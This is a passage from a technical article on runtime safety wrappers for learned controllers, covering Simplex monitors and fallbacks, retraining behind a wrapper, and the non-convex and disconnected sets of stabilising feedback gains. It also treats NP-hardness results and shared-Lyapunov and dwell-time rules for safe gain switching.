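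On the one-variable plant, suppose the state is 4 and the untrusted controller proposes a command of 1, which would take the state to 5.8. A switching wrapper sends -1 instead, and the state falls to 3.8. The filter only has to keep 1.2x + u ≤ 5, so it sends 0.2 and the state moves to exactly 5. The filter interferes less, but once the state is at 5, only a command of -1 holds it there, and any upward disturbance makes it unrecoverable. A filter on real hardware therefore needs a buffer inside the region.

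The filter, as Hobbs and colleagues formulate it, assumes that the command enters the plant's equations linearly and that some command always satisfies the constraints. If the command enters nonlinearly, the optimisation may not finish within a control period, and if no command satisfies the constraints, the filter has nothing safe to send. Engineers have used such filters on walking robots, Segways and robot swarms.

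Hobbs and colleagues recommend these filters because their corrections vary smoothly, but *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) lists rapid chattering among the filters' main drawbacks. Both can be right, because a correction that grows from zero doesn't jump, but small fluctuations in the state close to the boundary can still turn it on and off many times a second.

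### Handing control back and retraining

In the original Simplex design, a rejected controller stayed off until someone re-enabled it by hand. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) retrains the untrusted controller, a neural network, while the fallback is in control, and returns control to it automatically.

Their main test used a simulated rover that had to reach a target past 12 obstacles. The fallback brakes to a stop, turns to a safe heading and moves off. Braking from the top speed of 0.8 metres per second takes 0.2 metres. The monitor adds 0.2 metres of clearance and 0.01 metres for the gaps between sensors, so a rover at top speed is recoverable if the nearest obstacle is at least 0.41 metres away. The monitor simulates each proposed command for one step of 0.1 seconds and switches to the fallback if the resulting state would not be recoverable. It hands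 control back only when every obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, which rules out another switch for the next four steps.

While the fallback controller drives, the network still outputs commands, but they never reach the wheels. The wrapper simulates each command for a single step and adds it to the training data, with a penalty of 20,000 if it would have led to an unrecoverable state. Retraining doesn't invalidate the safety proof, but the proof assumes that the monitor has access to the full state and that its model of the plant is correct.

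The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which produced about 71,000 retraining updates. Phan and colleagues then ran the network without the wrapper from 1,000 starting points. Before retraining, it proposed an unrecoverable command in 100 of those runs and reached the target in 865. After retraining, it proposed an unrecoverable command in 8 and reached the target in 970. The improvement wasn't steady, since after 20,000 updates the average reward was lower than at the start and more runs timed out. The retrained network still needed the monitor, because those 8 runs remained even on the obstacle field it had trained on.

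A separate experiment on a simulated pendulum found that the penalty is essential. Networks trained on the fallback's commands wherever their own had failed the check proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, while networks trained on their own bad commands, with a penalty attached, did so in none. Training only on corrected commands gives a network no evidence that its own were bad. Engineers who train a controller behind a wrapper could easily make this mistake and not notice until they removed the wrapper.

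Phan and colleagues also tested an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Its fallback can only turn the pump off, because no command can remove insulin from the body. The wrapper can therefore prevent dangerously low blood sugar, if it acts early enough, but not dangerously high blood sugar. Retraining the network cut the number of runs with an unrecoverable command from 1,000 in 1,000 to none, although Phan and colleagues had deliberately undertrained it at first.

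### A fallback that nobody has verified

All these designs need a verified fallback, which can be the hardest part to provide for nonlinear plants. Mehmood and colleagues' Black-Box Simplex removes this requirement by checking the fallback's plans one at a time.

At each step, the untrusted controller proposes a command, and the fallback extends it into a sequence intended to keep the plant safe. The monitor simulates the sequence and accepts it only if it is permanently safe, meaning that the plant stays within its limits throughout the sequence and would remain within them if the last command repeated forever. If the sequence passes, the monitor stores it and sends its first command to the plant. If the sequence fails or the check takes too long, the plant follows the next command from the previously stored sequence.

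The proof is by induction. The system starts with a permanently safe sequence in storage. After each command runs, the rest of the sequence is still permanently safe, and the monitor replaces it only with another permanently safe sequence. The plant therefore always has a safe plan, whatever the two controllers send. Mehmood and colleagues prove separately that the untrusted controller keeps full command if its own commands are always recoverable, the fallback finds a safe continuation whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe sequence. Few real fallbacks would meet the second condition. The one in their robot experiment used a numerical optimiser that does not guarantee the best answer.

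The safety proof assumes an accurate model of the plant, an initial safe sequence and a way to prove from a finite simulation that the system will stay safe forever. In a test with 12 simulated robots crossing a circle, the monitor required that the robots end on straight paths that never meet. It rejected the untrusted controller's plan 10 times. All the robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units; the minimum allowed was 1.7.

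Mehmood and colleagues also simulated groups of F-16s flying towards the centre of a circle. The fallback was a set of neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system for pairs of aircraft. On its own, it let two of three aircraft pass within 175 feet of each other. With the monitor and a limit of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With 15 aircraft it was 1,500.5 feet. Half a foot of margin is enough in a simulation where the monitor's model is exact, but real aircraft would need the limit itself to absorb wind and modelling error. (The usual threshold for a near mid-air collision is 500 feet, so this limit has room for some.)

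The simulation could also be too slow. It ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, so a computer simulating 15 aircraft one after another could look only about seven seconds ahead in each two-second decision period. The aircraft needed almost a minute to reach the centre. A late check is not dangerous, because the aircraft continue to follow the stored sequence. But the initial stored sequence had every aircraft flying in circles, so if every check were late, they would keep circling and make no progress.

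### Several fallbacks and a region that changes with the road

Jäger and colleagues keep verified fallbacks but use more than one, and they let the recoverable region depend on the plant's surroundings. Their plant is a delivery robot that must stay within one metre of a path along a pavement. How far it can stray and still recover depends on how sharply the path bends. A single region valid for every bend would be needlessly small.

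They divide the range of curvatures into narrow bands. For each band and each fallback, they precompute which combinations of sideways error and heading error the fallback can correct without leaving the one-metre margin. The computation took about 100 minutes per fallback. While the robot drives, the monitor estimates the curvature of the path ahead and keeps only the states that are recoverable in every band the path might enter. This takes 0.028 milliseconds on average, out of a 50-millisecond control period. The guarantee assumes that the curvature estimate holds for as long as a recovery could take.

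The robot has a slow fallback controller that can recover it from a large region of states and a faster one that works from a smaller region. The monitor accepts a command if either fallback could recover the robot from the predicted state. During a recovery, control can pass from the slow fallback to the fast one, and it returns to the untrusted controller once the state is inside a small ellipse around the path. Jäger and colleagues write that switching is stable inside this ellipse, but their Lyapunov function describes the fallback, and nobody has shown that it decreases under the untrusted controller. After the handover, the robot's safety depends on the monitor continuing to check commands.

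The test results depend heavily on the model. Jäger and colleagues injected a fault that reversed the untrusted controller's steering. When the simulator used the same equations as the design, predicting one 0.05-second step was enough, and the robot stayed within 0.982 metres of the path in all 4,000 runs. With both fallbacks available, the untrusted controller stayed in command until the error averaged 0.439 metres, compared with 0.406 and 0.392 metres when only one fallback was available.

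On the physical robot, the same one-step prediction let the robot stray as far as 11.44 metres. The design equations leave out wheel slip, actuator delay and limits on acceleration, so the monitor often reacted too late for the robot to recover. Predicting ten steps ahead had been enough in a more detailed simulator. On the physical robot, it was enough for each fallback alone, but with both in use the robot exceeded the limit in 3 of 43 interventions. Predicting 15 steps ahead kept the robot within 0.69 metres in every run.

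Jäger and colleagues then had a neural network control the robot on an outdoor track, with a prediction of 12 steps, and in three runs the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of the path. They describe this as a guarantee of physical safety, which three runs cannot establish. The proof covers a robot that obeys the design equations, and they chose the longer prediction by trial to compensate for the real robot's departures from them. They propose adding the missing effects to the equations so that a calculated margin can replace the tuned one.

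## Why the set of safe gains is hard to describe

Unlike a Simplex monitor, a monitor that checks the gain doesn't have to wait for the state to near a boundary. For a known linear plant and a gain that will stay fixed, the eigenvalue test is enough. Blondel and Tsitsiklis (2000), in *A survey of computational complexity results in systems and control*, give an equivalent test that solves

(A + BK)P(A + BK)' + I = P

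for P, where I is the identity matrix, and accepts the gain if x'Px is positive for every nonzero x. The equations are linear in the entries of P, so a plant with ten state variables gives 55 equations in 55 unknowns, which any computer can solve quickly.

Engineers may want to set limits on the gains in advance, as they did on the X-15, or to know whether a learner can get from one good gain to a better one without passing through bad ones. Checking one gain at a time isn't enough for either, because both depend on the shape of the whole set of stabilising gains.

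For the one-variable plant that set is an interval. For the earlier two-variable plant, with u = K₁x₁ + K₂x₂, it is a triangle:

- K₁ + 0.2K₂ < 0.04
- K₁ - 1.8K₂ < 3.24
- 0.8K₂ - K₁ < 0.36

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as in a triangle. Bu, Mesbahi and Mesbahi (2019) prove in *On Topological Properties of the Set of Stabilizing Feedback Gains* that the set of stabilizing gains is always convex for a plant with two state variables and one command. With three state variables, the set usually isn't convex.

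### The average of two good gains can be bad

Take a vehicle whose command sets how fast its acceleration changes. Engineers call this plant a triple integrator, because position follows from the command by integrating three times. The controller uses three gains:

u = -(k₀ × position + k₁ × velocity + k₂ × acceleration)

This plant runs in continuous time, so it is stable only if every eigenvalue has a negative real part. The eigenvalues are the roots of s³ + k₂s² + k₁s + k₀ = 0. By the Routh-Hurwitz criterion, they all have negative real parts exactly when the three gains are positive and k₁k₂ > k₀. Roughly, k₀ pulls the vehicle towards its target and the other two gains damp the motion, so a stronger pull needs more damping.

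The gains (k₀, k₁, k₂) = (0.9, 1, 1) and (99, 10, 10) are both stabilising, because k₁k₂ is greater than k₀ in each case (1 > 0.9 and 100 > 99). Their average, (49.95, 5.5, 5.5), is destabilising, because 5.5 × 5.5 is only 30.25. With that gain, the vehicle swings around its target, and the swings double in size about every 2.9 seconds (if time is in seconds). Bu and colleagues use the same plant with (24, 5, 5) in place of (99, 10, 10), and the average is destabilising there too.

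Control software often averages gains. A learning algorithm may average its recent estimates to reduce noise, and engineers may smooth a handover by blending the old gain into the new one. A monitor that checked only the two ends would approve a straight blend from (0.9, 1, 1) to (99, 10, 10), even though the gains from about 0.1 per cent to 98.8 per cent of the way along are destabilising.

Separate limits on each gain fit this set badly. If the limits let k₁ and k₂ range from 1 to 10, then k₀ has to stay below 1, because the learner might set both to 1. These limits exclude (99, 10, 10) and most other stabilising gains with k₁ and k₂ in that range.

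The controller can still move safely between the two gains by first raising k₁ and k₂ together to 10 and then raising k₀ to 99, because every gain along that path is stabilising.

### When the set falls into separate pieces

A set is connected if a continuous path inside it joins any two of its points. Bu and colleagues prove that the stabilising gains form a connected set when the controller measures the full state and its commands can influence every part of that state.

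For a discrete-time plant with one command, any two stabilising gains are joined by a continuous path of stabilising gains. Each gain corresponds to exactly one set of eigenvalues, and small changes in the eigenvalues need only small changes in the gain. If all the eigenvalues of a stabilising gain are shrunk steadily to zero, their magnitudes stay below one, so the gain remains stabilising throughout. Every such path ends at the gain whose eigenvalues are all zero (-1.2 for the one-variable plant), so the paths from any two stabilising gains meet there.

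This helps a learner that improves its gain in small steps, but it doesn't make every small step safe. At (99, 10, 10), for example, lowering k₂ by one per cent puts the triple integrator on the edge of instability.

Many controllers measure only part of the state. With one measurement, y, and one command, the gain is a single number k, and the stabilising values can form several separate intervals. Bu and colleagues give this example:

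dx₁/dt = x₂
dx₂/dt = x₃
dx₃/dt = -0.133x₁ - 1.125x₂ - 0.625x₃ + u
y = 12.5x₁ + 7.5x₂ + x₃
u = -ky

The Routh-Hurwitz criterion reduces to two conditions: k must be greater than about -0.011, and 7.5k² - 6.6875k + 0.5701 must be positive. Both hold when k is between -0.011 and 0.095 or above 0.796. The loop is unstable when k is between 0.095 and 0.796.

Suppose a learner starts at k = 0.05 and changes k by at most 0.01 at a time. To reach the upper interval, it must use dozens of destabilising gains on the way. If a monitor rejects those gains, the plant stays safe but the learner is stuck in the lower interval. This limits performance, because at k = 10 the slowest part of the response dies out about ten times faster than it can with any gain in the lower interval. Bu and colleagues point out that the result of a gradient method, which follows the local slope of the function it minimises,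 therefore depends heavily on where it starts. A learner that could jump straight from 0.05 to 10 would avoid the problem, provided the software didn't smooth the jump into a gradual change.

For a plant with n state variables, Bu and colleagues prove that the number of stable intervals is at most n/2, rounded up, in both continuous and discrete time. In continuous time, an interval can end only at a gain that puts an eigenvalue on the edge of stability. There are at most n such gains, so they divide the number line into at most n + 1 intervals. Stable and unstable intervals normally alternate, and the two outermost intervals cannot both be stable, which gives the bound. The example above, with three state variables and two stable intervals, reaches this bound.

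The exception to this alternation is a single bad gain with good gains on both sides. If the coefficients 0.133, 1.125 and 0.625 become about 0.1304, 1.21 and 0.825, every k above -0.010 is stabilising except one, near 0.3402, at which the plant oscillates forever. A monitor that tested a grid of gains would almost certainly miss it. Bu and colleagues show that such cases are exceptional, because almost any small change in the plant removes them. But a small change can also widen the single bad gain into a range. Raising the coefficient 0.1304 to 0.1404 makes every k from 0.304 to 0.377 destabilising.

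### Structured gains and exponentially many pieces

The number of pieces can grow much faster when the gain matrix has to follow a pattern. Such patterns arise when each robot in a group measures only its neighbours, for example, so that many entries of K must be zero. Bu, Mesbahi and Mesbahi (2019), in *On Topological and Metrical Properties of Stabilizing Feedback Gains*, construct an example from a block with two state variables and one adjustable number, α. With one choice of their constants, the closed loop is

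x₁(k+1) = 9(1 - α)x₂(k)
x₂(k+1) = αx₁(k)

Every two steps multiply each variable by 9α(1 - α), so the loop is stable when that factor lies between -1 and 1, which means α is between -0.101 and 0.127 or between 0.873 and 1.101. At α = 0.5, the state more than doubles every two steps.

A plant made of ten such independent blocks, each with its own α, has 20 state variables. Each block has two separate ranges of stabilising gains, so the stabilising gains for the whole plant form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 separate pieces. A learner that moves in small steps through stabilising gains can search only the piece it started in, which in practice will often be the one containing the fallback gain.

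For n state variables, this construction gives 2 to the power n/2 pieces, with n/2 rounded down. Bu and colleagues credit Feng and Lavaei with a continuous-time construction that gives 2ⁿ⁻¹. These plants were constructed as hard cases, so they don't show that a typical network of robots has so many pieces. Bu and colleagues also give conditions that keep a patterned set connected. For example, a discrete-time set is connected if every state variable has its own command and the plant matrix A fits the required pattern. The controller can then cancel the plant's dynamics completely, and a straight line within the set connects every stabilising gain to the one that does so.

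### Switching between gains that are each stabilising

The discussion so far assumes that each gain stays fixed after the monitor approves it. A learner that keeps updating its gain can make the plant unstable even if each gain it proposes would keep the plant stable when held fixed.

Consider a plant with two state variables and a separate command for each, so that the gain can produce any closed loop. With gain G the closed loop is

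x₁(k+1) = 0.5x₁(k) + 2x₂(k)
x₂(k+1) = 0.5x₂(k)

and with gain H the roles are reversed:

x₁(k+1) = 0.5x₁(k)
x₂(k+1) = 2x₁(k) + 0.5x₂(k)

Both eigenvalues are 0.5 for each gain, so both gains easily pass the eigenvalue test. If G is held from x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, then x₁ goes to 2, 2, 1.5 and 1 over four steps while x₂ halves at each step, and the state then decays toward zero.

If the controller alternates G and H from the same starting point, the state goes to (2, 0.5), (1, 4.25), (9, 2.125) and (4.5, 19.06). Each pair of steps soon multiplies the state by about 4.49. Either transfer would be harmless on its own, but G feeds twice the value of x₂ into x₁, and H then feeds twice the enlarged x₁ back into x₂.

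A monitor that checked only eigenvalues would approve every gain proposed in this run, even as the state grew without limit. Safety therefore depends on the whole sequence of gains, so the monitor also needs a condition that links them, such as a shared Lyapunov function or a minimum dwell time.

(The average of G and H is destabilising as well, with an eigenvalue of 1.5. So the guarantee of convexity for two state variables fails once there are two commands.)

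Checking gains one at a time can also be too strict. Suppose one gain doubles x₁ and quarters x₂ at each step, and another quarters x₁ and doubles x₂. Holding either gain destabilises the plant, but alternating them halves both variables every two steps. Few engineers would want to rely on this, because the plant would diverge if the alternation stopped.

### How much computation the general questions need

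These examples are small enough to work out by hand, but for larger plants, several of the natural questions are NP-hard. Roughly, a fast method for answering any of them in every case would also give fast methods for thousands of scheduling, packing and routing problems for which none is known. "Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for NP-hard problems, though nobody has proved it.

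In *NP-hardness of some linear control design problems*, Blondel and Tsitsiklis (1994) considered an exactly known continuous-time plant and a lower and an upper bound for each entry of the gain matrix. They proved that deciding whether some gain matrix within those bounds stabilises the plant is NP-hard, even if the controller measures the full state. The same problem is at least as hard for control from partial measurements (static output feedback), which includes full measurement as a special case.

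Removing the bounds makes the problem easier under full measurement, because a simple condition on A and B then determines whether a stabilising gain exists. For partial measurements without bounds, Blondel and Tsitsiklis could not determine how hard the problem is in 1994, but they conjectured that it is also NP-hard.

The proof starts from a known NP-complete problem, deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. This is the same as putting a plus or minus sign in front of each number so that the total is zero. The proof turns the list into a matrix in which one unstable variable interacts with m stable ones. The designer may choose each interaction entry freely between -1 and 1.

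Write a for the list, padded with zeros to length m, and γ for the sum of its squares. Blondel and Tsitsiklis show that the best any choice of entries can achieve, on a certain measure of how strongly the interactions stabilise the matrix, is

m - S/(1 + γ)

where S is the smallest squared total that any choice of signs gives. They set the strength of the instability so that a stable matrix needs more than m - 1/(2(1 + γ)), which requires S to be less than one half. But S is the square of a whole number, so it has to be zero, and that means the list splits evenly. In the other direction, an even split supplies signs that make the matrix stable. Taking A = 0 and letting B be the identity matrix makes the closed-loop matrix equal to the gain, so a fast way to find stabilising gains within bounds would solve the puzzle.

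They also proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether one gain, using partial measurements, can stabilise several given plants. An engineer who wants one fixed gain for an aircraft at many speeds and altitudes faces a problem of this kind.

A related problem is to decide whether every closed-loop matrix is stable when each entry is known only to within bounds. Nemirovskii proved in 1993 that this is NP-hard in continuous time, according to a 2000 survey by Blondel and Tsitsiklis. It remains NP-hard even if only some entries in one row and one column can vary. A little uncertainty about the plant can therefore make it hard to check even a single gain, which is easy when the plant is known exactly.

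In 1978 Kharitonov proved that if each coefficient of a polynomial varies independently between bounds, testing four extreme polynomials is enough to determine whether the whole family is stable. The separate limits on the triple integrator's gains were easy to check because each gain is one coefficient of its polynomial. Matrices have no such shortcut, and even testing every case in which one entry varies and the others sit at their limits can miss an unstable matrix whose entries lie between their limits.

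Switching raises harder questions still, such as whether any finite pattern of two given closed-loop matrices, repeated forever, brings the state to rest. A computer could in principle try every pattern of at most 40 steps, but there are about a trillion patterns of exactly 40 steps. With no limit on length, the problem is undecidable according to the survey, so no algorithm can answer it correctly for every pair of matrices.

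A monitor that lets a learner switch freely between two approved gains must at least verify that every repeating pattern of switches is stable. In 2000 Blondel and Tsitsiklis knew of no algorithm for deciding this, and no proof that one was impossible.

### Why useful tests are still possible

These results concern methods that must always answer, always answer correctly and, in the NP-hard cases, always finish quickly. Engineers can relax any of those demands. Blondel and Tsitsiklis point out that people routinely solve NP-hard problems in practice, because the instances they meet are often much easier than the worst case. For bounded gains, algebraic methods can always settle the question in principle, although in 1994 computers could handle only about five or six unknown entries in reasonable time. Randomised methods can give an answer with any chosen confidence below certainty. They are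 better for estimating what share of gains is bad than for checking whether any bad gain exists, because random samples would almost never hit a single bad value like the one near 0.3402.

Another advantage of a wrapper is that its monitor does not have to determine whether every gain is safe. If a test cannot show that a gain is safe, the monitor uses the fallback. The test may reject many safe gains, as long as it never accepts an unsafe one.

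For example, suppose the plant runs in discrete time and engineers know an upper limit on the magnitude of each entry of the closed-loop matrix. If the limits in each row add up to less than 1, the largest magnitude among the state variables shrinks at every step, however the matrix changes within those limits. For ten state variables, the test takes 90 additions.

The larger row total in the closed loops for G and H is 2.5, so both gains fail the test, even though each is safe if the controller holds it. If the 2s were 0.2, the larger row total would be 0.7, and the largest state variable would shrink by at least 30 per cent at every step, however the controller switched between the gains.

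## Checking each proposed gain: a shared Lyapunov function or a minimum waiting time

The row test works because the largest magnitude among the state variables acts as a Lyapunov function that shrinks under every accepted gain. A monitor can use other shared Lyapunov functions in the same way, and some fit a particular plant much better. Alternatively, it can accept any stabilising gain if that gain stays in use long enough for its transient to fade.

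### One P for every accepted gain

Before operation, engineers fix a matrix P, which defines V = x'Px, and a number r below 1. The monitor then accepts a gain K only if

(A + BK)'P(A + BK) ≤ rP

This is the earlier Lyapunov inequality, with the same P and the same rate of decrease for every gain. With any accepted gain, each step reduces V to at most r times its current value, so V goes to zero even if the learner changes the gain at every step and always picks the worst one the monitor accepts. The fallback has to pass the same test, because otherwise V could rise after a rejection. The simplest way to ensure this is to take P from the fallback's own Lyapunov inequality.

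The square root of V behaves like a length, which makes disturbances easy to include. If a disturbance adds at most d to this length at each step, then

√V(k+1) ≤ √r √V(k) + d

and in the long run √V cannot stay above d/(1 - √r). For r = 0.95 that is about 39 times d. Raising r towards 1 lets more gains through but weakens the bound.

The set of accepted gains is convex. For a given state, averaging two gains averages the two next states. V is convex, so its value at the average of two states is at most the average of its values at those states. If both gains reduce V to at most r times its current value, so does any blend of them. A learner can therefore average accepted gains, and the control software can fade from one to another, without a new check. The accepted set is also convex in continuous time. The triple integrator's gains (0.9, 1, 1) and (99, 10, 10) therefore cannot both be accepted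 using the same P, because their average is destabilising.

### What a fixed P rejects

The two-variable plant is again the example, with no control as the fallback, V = x₁² + 10x₂² and r = 0.95. The fallback passes the check because V falls by at least 5 per cent at every step. The gains that pass form an ellipse covering about 11 per cent of the triangle of stabilising gains.

One of the rejected gains, K₁ = -0.64, K₂ = -1.6, brings the plant to rest from any state in two steps, which is as fast as any gain can. But from x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, the first step takes the state to (0.8, -0.64) and raises V from 1 to 4.7.

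A different P would work for this fast gain, but no single P works for both it and the fallback. Suppose the controller uses the fast gain for one step, then no control for four, and repeats. Each cycle reverses the state and makes it 31 per cent larger. Accepting both gains would therefore be unsafe if the monitor allows free switching, so the rejection isn't overly cautious in this case.

Blanchini, Miani and Mesquine point out in *A separation principle for linear switching systems* that some sets of closed loops are stable under every switching sequence but share no Lyapunov function of the form x'Px. These sets always share a Lyapunov function with flat-sided level sets, such as the row test's simple box. Finding that function can take a lot of computation, and there is no advance limit on how complicated it must be.

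Liberzon, Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of switched systems*, give an algebraic condition that guarantees that a shared P exists. Roughly, a single change of coordinates must make all the closed-loop matrices upper triangular, or all of them lower triangular. G and H from the alternating example fail this condition because one is upper triangular and the other is lower triangular.

If engineers know the candidate gains in advance, they can compute P instead of guessing it. With each K fixed, the test is linear in P, so a standard solver can search for one P for which every gain passes the test.

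### A quadcopter that picks from 81 gains

*Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated four-rotor aircraft. The learner chooses only from 81 gains, all certified before flight using the same P, so no gain needs checking during flight.

The controller first uses a model to cancel the aircraft's nonlinear dynamics. This leaves a linear plant whose state z has 14 entries: the errors in position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) in three directions, plus the heading angle and its rate. To build the list, Tsai and colleagues start from a nominal set of closed-loop eigenvalues. They multiply those for each direction by 0.8, 1 or 1.2 and combine the results with three settings for heading, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 gains. If Aᵢ is the closed-loop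 matrix for gain i, the continuous-time version of the test is

Aᵢ'P + PAᵢ ≤ -Q for all 81 gains

where Q is a matrix that makes z'Qz positive for every nonzero z.

The only disturbance in the proof comes from the path that the aircraft follows. The fourth derivative of that path pushes on the tracking error, and Tsai and colleagues assume that it never exceeds some size r₄. They show that under every gain in the list

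dV/dt ≤ -α|z|² + βr₄²

where α and β are constants that depend on P and Q but not on the gain. Now consider the set of states with V at most c. On its edge, |z|² is at least c/λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of P. If c is at least λβr₄²/α, V cannot rise there, so the set is invariant. Changing the gain doesn't make V jump either, because every gain uses the same V. The number c must also be small enough for the set to fit inside the limits on tracking error. If the path is too abrupt, no c meets both requirements.

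The learner is a neural network that estimates the long-run reward of each of the 81 gains and chooses one every 0.1 seconds. In the simulated task, the aircraft flew to a point just over a metre away and hovered there. Tsai and colleagues also ran 700 trials, some with randomly chosen gains, that started with V between 5 and 90 per cent of its limit. V never passed the limit.

In the ordinary trials, the network's typical hover error was 10.9 millimetres, 18 per cent less than the 13.3 millimetres from holding the middle gain on the list fixed. The middle gain may not be the best fixed choice, so some of the improvement might be possible without switching.

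Requiring one P limits the range of gains. Tsai and colleagues built a second list with multipliers of 0.6, 1 and 1.6. Each of its 81 gains is stabilising, but the solver found no shared P for them. When conditions matched the model, a network trained on this wider list stayed within limits on altitude, sideways distance and tilt as well as the certified one. With a sensing delay of 60 milliseconds, however, it stayed within them in only 2 per cent of runs, while the certified network did so in every run.

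The shared P may not be the reason for this, because the wider list also contains much stronger gains. Multiplying the four eigenvalues for one direction by 1.6 multiplies the position gain by about 6.6, compared with 2.1 for a multiplier of 1.2. High gains tolerate delay poorly, as in the one-variable plant, and the proof does not account for delay. Holding one of the strong gains fixed under the same delay would help distinguish the two explanations. With a delay of 100 milliseconds, no controller, certified or not, stayed within the limits.

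The proof doesn't cover wind either. In a wind of 2 metres per second, the network with the certified list met its arrival deadline in 82 per cent of runs, while the fixed gain and the network with the wider list met it in every run.

Tsai and colleagues leave continuous choices of gain to future work, but the proof already covers every weighted average of the 81 gains. These averages also pass the test because it is linear in Aᵢ.

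### Holding each gain for a minimum time

A monitor that wants to accept gains with no shared P can limit how often they change. For every stabilising gain there are numbers κ, at least 1, and ρ, below 1, such that after t steps

|x(k+t)| ≤ κρᵗ|x(k)|

where |x| is the length of the state. The number κ allows for transient growth, and ρ is the rate at which the state shrinks in the long run. The gain's own P supplies both. If V falls to at most r times its value at each step, then ρ is √r, and κ is the square root of the ratio between P's largest and smallest eigenvalues.

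Suppose all the accepted gains satisfy this with the same κ and ρ, and the wrapper holds each for at least τ steps. From one switch to the next, the length of the state is multiplied by at most κρᵗ with t at least τ, so by at most κ times ρ to the power τ. This factor is below 1 exactly when

τ > log κ / log(1/ρ)

The norm of the state then shrinks geometrically from one switch to the next, and between switches it never exceeds κ times its value at the last switch.

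For G and H, five steps are enough. The norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a state. The fifth power of either matrix has a norm of about 0.63, and higher powers have smaller norms. Four steps aren't enough, because alternating between G and H every four steps makes the state grow by about 0.8 per cent every eight steps.

The formula gives the same answer if engineers choose κ and ρ well. With ρ = 0.7, the smallest κ that works is about 4.4, and the formula requires a wait of more than 4.2 steps, which means five whole steps. With ρ = 0.9, the smallest κ drops to about 2.5, but the required wait rises to nine steps.

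With a fixed wait, the controller in use may perform unacceptably before the rule allows the next switch, as Hespanha (2003) points out. In a wrapper, this matters most when the monitor needs to return to the fallback. The monitor can switch back early if it then holds the fallback for longer. The untrusted gain can lengthen the state by at most a factor of κ, however soon the monitor drops it, so the fallback needs more than 2 log κ / log(1/ρ) steps to make up for both transients. If G is the untrusted gain and H the fallback, direct calculation shows that a shorter wait of six steps is enough. G lengthens the state by at most a factor of 2.12, and six steps of H reduce it to at most 0.38 of its length, so each cycle shrinks the state by at least 19%.

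The waits don't all have to be long either. In *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, Hespanha and Morse prove that switching among stable linear systems preserves stability if it is slow enough on average. In discrete time, after k steps and n switches, the state's length is at most κⁿ⁺¹ρᵏ times its starting value. This bound still goes to zero if n is at most k/τ plus a fixed allowance and τ exceeds the same threshold as before. The allowance permits bursts of quick switches, but each extra switch it permits can multiply the transient by κ.

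### A learner behind a waiting rule

*Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (Nakamura, Ito and Ishii, 2026) applies such a rule to a learning algorithm that chooses among N controllers. The plant is known and may be nonlinear, and the disturbances are unknown but bounded. The cost of each state and command can change over time, and the algorithm learns each step's cost function only after acting.

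The algorithm infers the disturbance from each observed transition, then simulates how every other controller would have performed under the same disturbances and calculates its cost. It favours controllers with low total cost so far, using a standard method called Hedge. Hedge makes each controller's probability proportional to exp(-η × total cost), where η sets how quickly the algorithm learns.

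Drawing a new controller from these probabilities at every step would cause needless switching, so the algorithm keeps its last choice if that choice's probability has risen. If the probability has fallen, the algorithm keeps the choice with a chance equal to the new probability divided by the old one. Each controller is still chosen with the probability that Hedge assigns it, but switches are as rare as possible. A separate filter then blocks any switch until the current controller has run for τ steps.

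The state guarantee depends only on the filter. Every controller must satisfy the earlier bound with the same κ and ρ, plus a term βW for disturbances of size at most W. If τ exceeds log κ / log(1/ρ), then for any sequence of requests

|x(t)| ≤ κ|x(0)| + (κ/(1 - κρ^τ) + 1)βW

A separate guarantee covers performance, measured by regret, which is the algorithm's expected total cost minus that of the best single controller chosen with hindsight. Nakamura and colleagues prove that regret over T steps grows no faster than √(T log N). A run 100 times as long has a regret bound only ten times as large, so the bound on average regret per step falls. The waiting rule multiplies the bound by at most roughly √τ and doesn't change how it grows with T. The regret bound needs more assumptions than the state bound: costs must vary smoothly enough, two runs under the same controller and disturbances must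 converge, and the disturbances and costs must not depend on the algorithm's random choices.

In Nakamura and colleagues' numerical example, four gains each stabilise a two-variable plant, but alternating between two of them at every step makes the plant unstable. With κ = 5.2 and ρ = 0.78, the formula requires a waiting time of more than 6.6 steps, so they use τ = 7. Removing the filter made both the state and the regret much larger when they designed the costs to encourage switching between the two incompatible gains. Removing it made little difference when the costs changed at random, so ordinary testing could easily have missed the problem.

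A wait of seven steps is barely enough for the proof, because the factor κρ^τ is 0.91. If the plant starts at rest and disturbances are no larger than 0.2, the formula guarantees only that the length of the state stays below about 289. Waiting 14 steps would lower that bound to 34. Engineers who need to keep a plant within its operating limits may therefore have to wait much longer than stability alone requires.

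### Estimating the wait when the plant is unknown

The calculation of κ and ρ assumes that engineers know the plant. Chekan, Etesami and Langbort (2026), in *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching*, estimate the wait from data instead. In their problem, the plant switches between several modes, each with its own unknown A and B. On entering a mode, the algorithm is given the next one and chooses when to switch and which gain to use until then. Their example is a patient on a series of treatments, where the doctor names the next drug but switching too early could harm the patient.

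If the modes were known, the wait in the present mode would be at least one step and at least

τ = (log cᵢ + log cⱼ + log(1/a)) / log(1/(1 - h))

Here cᵢ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the current mode's P, and cⱼ is the same ratio for the next mode. Apart from noise, V falls by at least a fraction h at each step. The designer chooses a number a below 1. At each switch, the expected squared length of the state must be at most a times its value at the previous switch, plus a constant for noise.

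This is close to the earlier formula, with cᵢ corresponding to κ² and 1 - h to ρ², but it has an extra term with cⱼ. Only the present mode acts between the two switches, so its ratio is enough to compare the state at both ends. The extra term therefore makes the waiting time longer than necessary to meet this requirement.

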